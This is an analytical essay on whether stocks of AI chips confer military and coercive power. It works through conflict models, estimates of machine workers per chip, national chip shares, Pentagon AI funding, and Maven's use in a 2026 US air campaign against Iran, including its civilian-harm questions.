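Valuable civilian uses for compute would seem to strengthen the paradox, because a chip that is flying drones can't also write software for paying customers. The more a state earns from its chips, the more it gives up by using them in war. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's equations, a side that is four times as productive as its rival in civilian work, and no better at fighting, buys half as many weapons and, with d at 1, has a one in three chance of winning. *The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1997) found that becoming more productive in civilian work can reduce a side's share of income, while a larger initial endowment raises it.

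A stock of chips does both of these things, and it can also make weapons more effective. Suppose compute multiplies the productivity of A's civilian work by v and the effectiveness of each of its weapons by e. Adding e to Garfinkel and Skaperdas's equations gives A odds of (e/v)^(d/(d+1)) to 1, as long as both sides still produce something besides weapons. If compute improves civilian work and weapons equally, the odds stay even. If it quadruples civilian productivity but makes weapons 16 times as effective, A's odds are two to one when d = 1. The paradox therefore holds unless compute improves a state's weapons more than its civilian work.

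This may overstate the handicap. A state that diverts chips to military use gives up only the least useful work its chips were doing, which may be worth far less than the average. If the whole drone force needs only a small part of the stock, the lost work hardly matters. The model also assumes that the two sides fight over everything they produce, and few wars are about that much. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, say that productivity and power tend to be inversely related, but not always. They also cite work by Gonzalez suggesting that a society might turn down a better technology, even a free one, to avoid the strategic disadvantage of being more productive. Their example is the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century AD but which did not come into general use until the eleventh. Governments now competing for AI chips do not seem worried about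 that disadvantage.

The poorer side also can't add force just by being willing to sacrifice more. In the drone example, B could conscript another 10,000 operators and would still fly 4,000 sorties, because it is short of airframes. It can fly more only if it can build or import them.

### Lanchester's square law

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a different account of what numbers are worth in 1916. Suppose that every unit can aim at any enemy unit, and that each unit of A destroys α enemy units a day while each unit of B destroys β. The two forces shrink at the rates

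dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

and the quantity αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. Fighting strength is therefore proportional to the quality of the units but to the square of their number. A larger force gains twice over, because it fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to spread its own shots across.

Suppose A's and B's drones are equally good and shoot at one another until one side has none left. Without compute, A loses all 2,000 of its drones and B keeps 3,464 of its 4,000. With compute, A's 10,000 drones destroy all of B's, and 9,165 survive. Compute gives A five times as many drones in the air and 25 times the fighting strength. Each of B's drones would then have to be 6.25 times as good as one of A's for B to force a draw.

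The square law applies to direct, aimed fire. Strength grows only in proportion to numbers in ancient hand-to-hand combat, where each fighter faces one opponent at a time, and in modern indirect fire, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). Under this linear law, A would lose 4,000 drones destroying B's 4,000, and B could force a draw with drones 2.5 times as good. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) drops the assumption that every fighter can reach every opponent. In its simulated battle between two drone swarms, each drone's weapon has a limited range and rate of fire, so a commander can weigh having more drones against having better weapons.

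Many attack drones fly at a target while the defender tries to shoot them down, rather than fighting other drones. Wayne Hughes, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, modelled missile battles between warships this way in 1995, subtracting the missiles each side can intercept from those the other side fires. If B can stop 1,500 drones a day, 500 of A's original 2,000 get through. If A sends 10,000, 8,500 get through, which is 17 times as many. Machine labour may therefore matter most to an attacker who can almost overwhelm the enemy's defences.

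Lanchester's equations also leave out luck. Hirshleifer points out that they are the limit of the ratio form as d becomes infinite, when the larger force, adjusted for quality, is certain to win. In that limit, A's compute raises its chance of winning from 0 to 1, rather than from 1/3 to 0.71. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since large forces sometimes lose to smaller ones of similar quality.

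The standard equations assume that neither side receives reinforcements, which leaves out one of the main effects of machine labour. Suppose A loses 10% of its airframes on each sortie and can't replace them. At 2,000 sorties a day, it loses 200 airframes a day and can keep up that rate for 40 days. With machine operators it starts at 10,000 sorties a day but loses 1,000 airframes on the first day, and by the tenth day it has fewer than B's original 4,000. Either way, each airframe flies ten sorties on average, so A gets about 100,000 sorties in total, and compute only lets it fly them sooner. That could be decisive in a short war, but in a long one A would need factories that could replace airframes as fast as it lost them.

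### Skill, secrecy and will

The production formula includes the number of sorties but not how well commanders use them. Hirshleifer notes that an effectiveness coefficient on each side's effort could account for differences in use. If a machine-flown sortie achieved half as much as a human-flown one, A's 10,000 sorties would be worth 6,000, and its chance of winning would be 0.60. Such a coefficient can describe poor aim, but it only crudely represents the tactical skill that Biddle thinks decides battles. A commander who sends drones against decoys may waste all the sorties, whether there are 2,000 or 10,000, and coordinating five times as many may be harder.

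Secrecy matters because most disputes end in a bargain. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if fighting destroys part of what two sides are fighting over, both can do better by dividing it according to their chances of winning a war. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Without compute, A could expect about 27 from fighting and B about 53, so any deal that gives A between 27 and 47 leaves both better off than fighting. With compute, A expects 57 from fighting and B only 23, so the range rises to between 57 and 77, and A could gain 30 without fighting.

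A gains them only if B knows about the machine operators and believes they work. If B still thinks A can fly only 2,000 sorties, it will offer A at most 47. A will accept no less than 57, so they fight. Troops and aircraft are hard to hide, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a data centre is running drones or answering customers' questions. A may also have reason not to prove what its software can do, because a demonstration would help B defend against it.

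These models represent each side's will as the value it puts on the prize. In Hirshleifer's example, which uses the difference form, two sides face identical costs, but one values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units of effort. The second does best by committing nothing and accepting the 7% of the prize that the winner does not take. It gives in because it values the prize less, even though it can buy force on the same terms as its opponent.

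## How a stock of chips becomes a workforce

The drone model did not specify how many machine workers a unit of compute can run. Engineers know how fast the chips are and can often estimate the size of the AI model, but nobody has a good figure for how many tokens a worker uses in a day. Depending on which plausible guess is used, the same chips might support 500,000 workers or fewer than 2,000.

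### From operations to tokens

Many large language models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and engineers call these the active parameters. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains, so a token costs about two operations per active parameter. That gives a simple formula:

tokens per second = (chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in use) / (2 × active parameters)

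A stock of 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, so at 30% utilisation the stock does 3 × 10^19 useful operations a second. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the chips can process 150 million tokens a second, or about 13 trillion a day.

The 13 trillion tokens include those the model reads as well as those it writes. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, reads far more than it writes because it must take in documents, search results and the record of its own earlier steps. In one of the patterns Epoch AI uses to represent agents, the model reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. At that ratio, the chips would write about 500 billion tokens a day.

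### From tokens to workers

Reports from two companies give an idea of how many tokens a day's work takes. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That buys about 5 million written tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, from the American company Anthropic, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper open-weight Chinese model.

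Both reports describe people working with AI, so they only approximate machines working alone. Another estimate uses the speed of a running copy. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, and a copy running at that speed all day would produce 3 million tokens. Dividing 500 billion tokens by 3 million gives about 165,000 machine workers, each running for the equivalent of three eight-hour shifts.

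The real number is lower because the chips also have to read the model from memory. A model can read a whole document at once, but it writes one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch its parameters again for each one. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes even when compressed. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so a rack serving one user could write only about 1,150 tokens a second, however fast it did the arithmetic. Operators get round this limit by serving hundreds of users with each fetch.

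Long tasks undo much of that gain. The chips store what each copy has read and must fetch it for every new token, and the arithmetic also grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million Blackwell chips could write 6 billion tokens a second if agents read 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, but only 500 million if they read 128,000. Reading five times as much accounts for a factor of five in this twelvefold drop, and the extra work of handling long texts accounts for the remaining factor of 2.4.

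The table applies the same twelvefold drop to the 100,000 H100s. This probably overstates their performance, because H100s have less memory than Blackwell chips and are linked by slower connections.

| Written tokens per worker per day | Workers, reading 25,000 per 1,000 written | Workers, reading 128,000 per 1,000 written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Meta average) | 500,000 | 42,000 |
| 3 million (writing nonstop) | 165,000 | 14,000 |
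| 5 million (Apple limit, Opus 4.7) | 100,000 | 8,300 |
| 25 million (Apple limit, Kimi K2.6) | 20,000 | 1,700 |

A world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would support between about 2 million and 25 million machine workers, with copies writing nonstop. Even the low figure exceeds the number of people on active duty in the American armed forces, about 1.3 million. But the estimate counts only running copies of a model and doesn't measure whether any of them could do a soldier's or an analyst's job.

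### Whether the copies can do the work

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own research business. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities. A research institute's standards may be stricter than a supply depot's, and a model that can't do a whole job can still do parts of it. But if the best model can't do a job, a state gets no more of it done by running 14,000 copies than by running one.

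The non-profit METR measures AI models by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. By May 2026, METR had put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

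METR warns against reading too much into these numbers. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones. The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work unsupervised. Most of the tasks also involve software, where a computer can check the answer.

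A 50% success rate is poor by the standards of most military work. Suppose a model completes 16-hour tasks half the time, and has the same chance of making a mistake that makes the task fail in each hour's worth of work. It will then complete tasks of about five hours 80% of the time, and tasks of about 14 minutes 99% of the time. Real failures probably don't follow such a neat rule, but a commander who needs near-certainty can still use machine workers only for tasks much shorter than those they complete half the time.

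Failures also use up tokens. If half of all attempts fail and someone can tell which ones, each finished task takes two attempts on average, and the workforce of 14,000 does the work of 7,000. A programmer can often spot a failure by running the program. A wrong judgement about whether a convoy is carrying missiles is much harder to spot, and running the model again may just repeat the mistake.

### Other reasons not to count chips

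The H100-equivalent, the usual unit for a stock of chips, is a poor guide to how many machine workers the stock can run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to this unit by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit operations, which ignores memory, an important constraint on long tasks. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's compute grew 2.6-fold over a recent year by this sort of count, while its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Two countries with equal numbers of H100-equivalents could therefore have very different machine workforces.

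In an emergency, a state could stop training new models and use those chips to enlarge its machine workforce within days, though it would fall behind if its rival kept training. It might also get more work out of the chips it already uses for inference. Clancy and Naugle cite projections that assume inference servers operate only 40% of the time, against 80% for training servers. People ask fewer questions at night, so the state could use those hours for work that can wait, such as processing a backlog of intercepted messages.

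Electricity limits the stock too. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts. That is 850 watts per worker if the chips run 165,000 machine workers, less than an electric kettle uses, or 10 kilowatts per worker if they run 14,000. The whole world stock needed over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

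A stock of chips also loses value quickly, although the chips can keep working for years. The H100 came out in 2022, and by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. If the world stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a state that holds 10% of it and buys nothing more will hold under 4% after one year and 1.5% after two. An aircraft carrier can serve for 50 years, but a government that wants a lasting lead in chips has to keep buying them, much as it has to keep paying soldiers.

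Chips have become hard to buy, even for the richest customers. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of compute, because new factories take years to build. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to produce tokens to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while its rough indicators suggest that demand is growing about tenfold. A defence ministry that suddenly wants a million more chips therefore mostly has to take them from somebody else.

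### Who holds the stock

The United States has 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026). These estimates rest largely on customs records. IAPS quotes shares of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union from an earlier study by Pilz and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025).

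Pilz and colleagues looked at a sample of large supercomputers, while the newer estimate tries to trace all AI chips, so the difference between their figures probably doesn't mean that China's share fell by a third in 18 months. Both put the United States far ahead of China, by five to one in the older data and seven to one in the newer.

Smuggling makes China's share of the world stock hard to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total. Chinese companies were known to own about 5% of the world stock, and adding the smuggled chips would raise that to roughly 8%.

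China is also a long way from making up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese producer, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be around 1% if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips, which American export controls restrict.

Epoch AI estimates that private companies own most of the stock, and that the share held by the five big American owners rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google held the most. Much of this compute is not used for the famous AI models. Google and Meta use a significant part of theirs to choose which advertisements and posts people see, which is very profitable. In China too, most of the chips that Epoch AI counts belong to companies, not to the state.

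### What the Pentagon asked for

The American military has asked Congress for $29.5 billion in the 2027 budget for an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres, supercomputers and AI chips (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). At $30,000 per H100 chip, that would buy nearly a million chips if none of the money went on buildings or power.

That is a lot of money for a government computing project but not for the AI industry. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The Pentagon's request is about 4% of that, although the companies' total also covers things like Amazon's warehouses. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the AI Arsenal would cost about as much as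 nine months of that spending at the same rate.

Congress had not approved the money by 19 November 2026. The administration put $350 billion of its defence plans, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, into a separate request, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The $46 billion presumably includes the AI Arsenal and some related projects. The administration wanted Congress to pass this request through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

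Reconciliation looked unlikely by the autumn. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) reports that in October the government was running on temporary funding, and Congress had passed neither the reconciliation bill nor the regular defence budget. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

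The senators' draft budget keeps nearly $69 billion of the request by moving it into regular spending, but the items that MeriTalk singles out are missile defence, drones and munitions. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains about shallow stocks of munitions and argues that "one-time infusions of cash alone" won't fix the military's problems. The senators may have been right about what ran short first in 2026. Their objection to one-off payments also applies to chips, since a stock bought once soon shrinks as a share of the world's total.

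The Pentagon could rent computing or buy AI services instead of owning data centres, but it is short of money for that too. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that commands mostly pay for AI software from the same accounts as training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran has drained those accounts. An emergency request of $87.6 billion in June included no money specifically for such software. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he discloses that it would benefit from the funding he wants.

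### Whether a state can take private chips

A government that owns few chips might still command many in a crisis. In the United States, the main legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose most important powers expire unless Congress renews them. The act lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other customers. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Computing seems to count as a service and a data centre as a facility, so a president could plausibly order a cloud company to serve the military first.

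Outright seizure is legally riskier. The act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Other laws let the government take over plants that refuse defence orders, but Congress wrote them with factories in mind, and it is unclear whether they cover data centres. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for what it takes. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 gives the state a more explicit power to requisition civilian resources, also with compensation.

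A government that seized the chips would also need a model and people to keep both running, and these often come from different companies. If the government took over a Microsoft data centre that OpenAI rents, it would not automatically get OpenAI's model or its engineers. American companies also have data centres abroad, where the host government may disagree about who gets to use them first. And a data centre built for ordinary customers may not be secure enough for military secrets.

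An agreement made in advance would avoid some of these problems. American airlines already promise aircraft to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in exchange for government business in peacetime, and the Pentagon called on 18 of their planes for the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021. A similar agreement for computing could set the price, security rules and staffing before a war. But if demand for tokens keeps exceeding supply, the reserve would cost the companies more than idle seats cost an airline.

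America's 72% share therefore overstates what its armed forces could use at short notice, though they might not need much of it. One per cent of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000, more than in the worked example.

### Same model, different numbers

Open-weight models make it harder for a state to have better machine workers than its rivals. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a Senate hearing that the United States leads China by six to 12 months, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He also accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers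 of a better one.

The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that the length of task models can handle doubles about every four months. If so, a state relying on open-weight models about four months behind its rival's models can automate tasks only about half as long. That gap could matter a great deal for a job that models have only just become able to do, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, but it matters very little for translating routine radio traffic, which older models can already do.

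A lead in chips lasts longer than a lead in models, because publishing a model does not give anyone the hardware to run it. If the United States and China ran the same open-weight model on all their chips, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China, or fewer copies that each reason for longer.

More copies stop helping once there are enough to do the whole job. If 5,000 machine translators can handle every message a state intercepts, the state with 35,000 has no advantage in translation. Models are also becoming more efficient, so a fixed job needs fewer and fewer chips, and a state with few chips can eventually do it too. The advantage of a large stock lasts in work that has no natural end, such as searching for weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks or testing weapon designs in simulation.

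### A proposed measure of national AI power

Clancy and Naugle try to measure both the quantity and the quality of a nation's AI power. Their measure includes the nation's total computing speed in zettaFLOPS and the number of leading models it has in the newest generation, in the last three generations, and in all generations together. They borrow the idea of generations from air forces, which sort fighters the same way. A small fleet of fifth-generation jets would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones.

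They also propose measuring how far a nation depends on others by calculating what share of its computing and of its models is its own. A Gulf state might score well on computing speed but badly on independence if American companies own its data centres and supply its models.

A world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents comes to 15 zettaFLOPS. At the latest national shares, the United States would have about 11 zettaFLOPS and China about 1.5. Nobody knows whether a gap of that size gives a military or coercive advantage. Clancy and Naugle call their measures "notional and qualitative only" and have not tested them against any real contest between states, though they plan to turn their model into a quantitative simulation.

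The comparison with aircraft is also limited because an air force with one excellent fighter design still has to build every plane, while a state with one excellent AI model can copy it onto all its chips in hours. A second model of the same quality adds little except protection against a flaw shared by every copy of the first. Older models add even less, since the same chips could run the newest one. Counting models may therefore overstate the current workforce of a country with many competing AI companies, although that competition helps it develop the next model.

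## Replacing intelligence analysts and planning staff

Intelligence analysts and planning staff work mainly with images, messages, maps and schedules, so a machine can do parts of their jobs without a body. In 2026 the United States fought a large air war against Iran using software that did some of this work. The war gives a rough idea of how much computing such work takes and what machine analysts add to a force.

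### From a sighting to a strike

A targeting staff turns information about the enemy into orders to fire. Its members search pictures, intercepted messages and reports for possible targets, identify and locate each one, and discard those that would be unlawful or pointless to hit. They rank the rest, assign each to a unit that can reach it, get a commander's approval, and check afterwards what the strike did.

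Air strikes need more planning than artillery fire. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the American process, which takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of a day's flying. Planners match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft, and the aircraft to a crew, tankers and escorts. They also set call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times. They lock the target list 36 hours before flying starts, because a late addition takes aircraft from other missions and disrupts the plans for their tankers and escorts. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the delay repeatedly frustrated the American commander, General Tommy Franks.

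Much of this planning happens in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters often hold different versions. A planner with an old copy may not know that a building has moved from the target list to the no-strike list.

### What Maven automates

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. The software puts these detections on a single map with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces. The version for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

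An operator who picks a target sees a ranked list of the aircraft or launchers that could hit it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The operator can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Previously, staff had to copy information between eight or nine systems.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before this technology his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Much of the time saved may therefore come from connecting databases, which takes little computing power.

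The Pentagon later added Anthropic's Claude, though it has since fallen out with the company. Users can ask a language model questions in plain English, have it look for patterns across thousands of detections, or have it suggest courses of action. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats these figures but gives no measurements to support them.

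People still check the machine's labels and approve the strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools are unlikely to be reliable at choosing weapons or planning how a particular aircraft should attack. They found no public reports of an AI system that manages the whole air-planning process. Maven's most famous result comes from the army, which uses it mainly to direct artillery and missiles.

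### Twenty people instead of 2,000

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments, used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq. It did so with roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeated the comparison in July 2026 and dated the result to 2022. The summary published by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre behind both papers, shows that their notes cite the 2024 paper. The two papers are therefore a single piece of evidence.

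The figure for 2003 comes from a war, but the figure of 20 comes from exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The Pentagon says they began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise at the corps' headquarters. Later exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The first test of Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Many of the interviewees had helped to build Maven, so they had reasons to think well of it. "Performance" could also mean speed, accuracy or the number of targets, and a cell might match another on only one of these. Practice targets have no civilians nearby, and an enemy in a real war will try to hide or use decoys.

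The comparison also doesn't separate Maven's effect from 20 years of other improvements, such as better satellites and faster networks. The 20 people don't include the software's engineers, who came from at least 21 companies. Nobody has measured the true saving well, but it is probably large. Even if 200 people were needed to replace the 2,000, that would be a tenfold reduction.

Whether replacing staff with software adds force depends on whether the army could have hired the people. It found 2,000 in 2003, so for a single headquarters Maven would mostly save salaries. An army that wanted such a cell at every headquarters would run short of experienced staff much sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite an Air Force Institute of Technology dissertation which found that a lack of people limits the air-planning process.

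The case for machines is stronger when the work would take more analysts than anyone could hire. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts. Most of the images presumably show nothing of military interest, but someone has to check them to find the ones that do.

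### The air war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign, Operation Epic Fury. After 38 days they had hit more than 13,000, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), an analysis by a US Air Force officer.

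Estimates of what Maven contributed vary widely. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not explain where that figure comes from. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, compared the attack with a real campaign, saying it was double the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026).

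A third comparison makes the increase look far bigger. Jessica Dorsey, a researcher at Utrecht University, pointed out that the coalition against Islamic State took six months to carry out about 2,000 strikes, while the United States hit that many targets in Iran in four days. Her comparison appears in Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting. But much of the difference probably comes from the number of targets available. Islamic State had few large bases, while Iran had airfields, missile factories and naval ports that American intelligence had been watching for years.

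The pace of the strikes fell during the war. CSIS counted between 300 and 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), and 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day. Planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets long in advance, so the first day's total is better evidence of how many prepared strikes the Americans could launch at once than of how quickly Maven can find new targets.

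Some of the gains in speed would have been hard to achieve by adding staff. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot flying towards a missile battery needs the warning before he gets there, and hiring more people to pass messages would not have got it to him in seconds.

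### How many chips the war needed

Defense Department users got through about 20 billion tokens on the busiest day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That was about 45 times the previous peak. The figure is for one day, not an average, and it probably includes a lot of work unrelated to Iran. (The article describes tokens as individual mathematical operations. If they were, a single H100 could have done the whole day's work in 20 microseconds.)

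Twenty billion tokens a day is about 231,000 a second. Take the same assumptions as before, with a model of 100 billion active parameters and chips that do 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then

chips = (231,000 × 2 × 10^11) / (3 × 10^14) ≈ 150

At $30,000 each, these chips would cost about $4.6 million. The formula is idealised because it ignores the time chips spend fetching data from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, the Pentagon would have needed about 1,500 chips, or 0.01% of a world stock of 15 million, at a cost of $46 million.

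The Pentagon's peak of 20 billion tokens a day can also be converted into machine workers. If agents read 25 tokens for every one they wrote, they would have written about 770 million of the 20 billion. At 3 million written tokens a day each, that is roughly 250 machine workers running around the clock. In reality, people probably used most of the tokens to ask questions and summarise documents. Meta's employees used about 2 trillion tokens a day, a hundred times the Pentagon's peak.

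The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, worried about running out of computing power, although the world clearly had enough chips for this work. He told a conference that his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but "can we keep up?" Secret work has to run on classified networks, where few companies' models were available. The Pentagon could therefore have been short of approved computing while commercial data centres held the chips it needed. Stanley did not say that a shortage of computing had delayed any strike.

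The token count omits image recognition, which may take more computing power than processing the tokens because Maven's models search so much video. It also omits model training, Palantir's ordinary servers, spare capacity for busy periods and the onboard computers in drones and missiles. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the military was already using Maven's image recognition in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, so a basic version can't need a modern stock of chips. Searching every feed with the best available models could take far more computing power than that basic version.

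If the omitted work took 100 times as much computing as the tokens in the lower-efficiency estimate, the total would be about 150,000 chips, or 1% of the world stock. China could supply that many too, so the United States' sevenfold lead in chips would give it little advantage in this kind of work. The lead would matter more if each target came to need hundreds of agents working for days.

### What ran short

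Missiles were much scarcer than chips. CSIS estimates that the United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and about 1,100 JASSMs, another long-range type, and could need nearly four years to replace them, according to Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets*. By April it had also used more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. One interceptor costs over $4 million, about the price of the 150 chips. The interceptors together cost at least $4.8 billion, about 100 times as much as the 1,500 chips.

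Machine analysts can make an ammunition shortage worse by finding more targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units using Maven will run out of shells quickly unless resupply also speeds up. They propose software to track stocks and plan deliveries, and expect writing it to be easier than getting the data, much of which is in spreadsheets held by individual units. Even with perfect planning, units could receive only the shells that factories had already made.

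By July the Americans had also run short of useful targets near the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. A truce had collapsed and American aircraft had been bombing the area for two weeks. Cooper then advised the White House to stop because the targets were "mostly exhausted", according to a report by the news site Axios, relayed in *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets* (Güngör, 2026).

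According to Mail.ru's Russian summary of the same *Axios* report, the military had run out of targets only in the area around the strait, though some accounts have taken this to mean all of Iran. The summary adds that the military had yet to hit 20% of the original campaign's targets, and that Cooper suggested returning to major combat if President Donald Trump wanted to go further. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that interceptors were running low and that Iranian retaliation could put American troops and allies at risk. Trump had been leaning towards a bigger attack, but he suspended the strikes on 24 July. Although more machine analysts could have added targets to the list, they could not have protected the troops from retaliation.

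The Americans also failed to check some targets properly. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guards base. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Breaking Defense puts it at 175 or more. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so Maven's part in the attack is still unclear.

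The Iranian Red Crescent says that American and Israeli strikes damaged more than 20,000 civilian buildings, including 17,353 homes. That count includes buildings damaged by strikes on nearby military targets, so it doesn't measure how often planners chose the wrong building. Shabibi studied earlier American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm to civilians. He could not show that it had increased harm either, because it is still secret which strikes used Maven.

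Army leaders hope that firing units with Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about what to strike and what to leave alone. If a 20-person cell did this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

Machines could do more of the checking, and there was plenty of computing power for it. An extra 10 million tokens for each of the 13,000 targets, enough to process about 75 long books, would have added an average of 3.4 billion tokens a day, or about a sixth of the peak. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for tools to prevent such harm and so don't get them. But a machine checker with only old pictures of Minab might have repeated the mistake, however many tokens it used.

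### Whether the strikes won concessions

Cooper said that Epic Fury achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. That may be largely true, but it describes damage to Iran, and coercion succeeds only if Iran's leaders change what they do.

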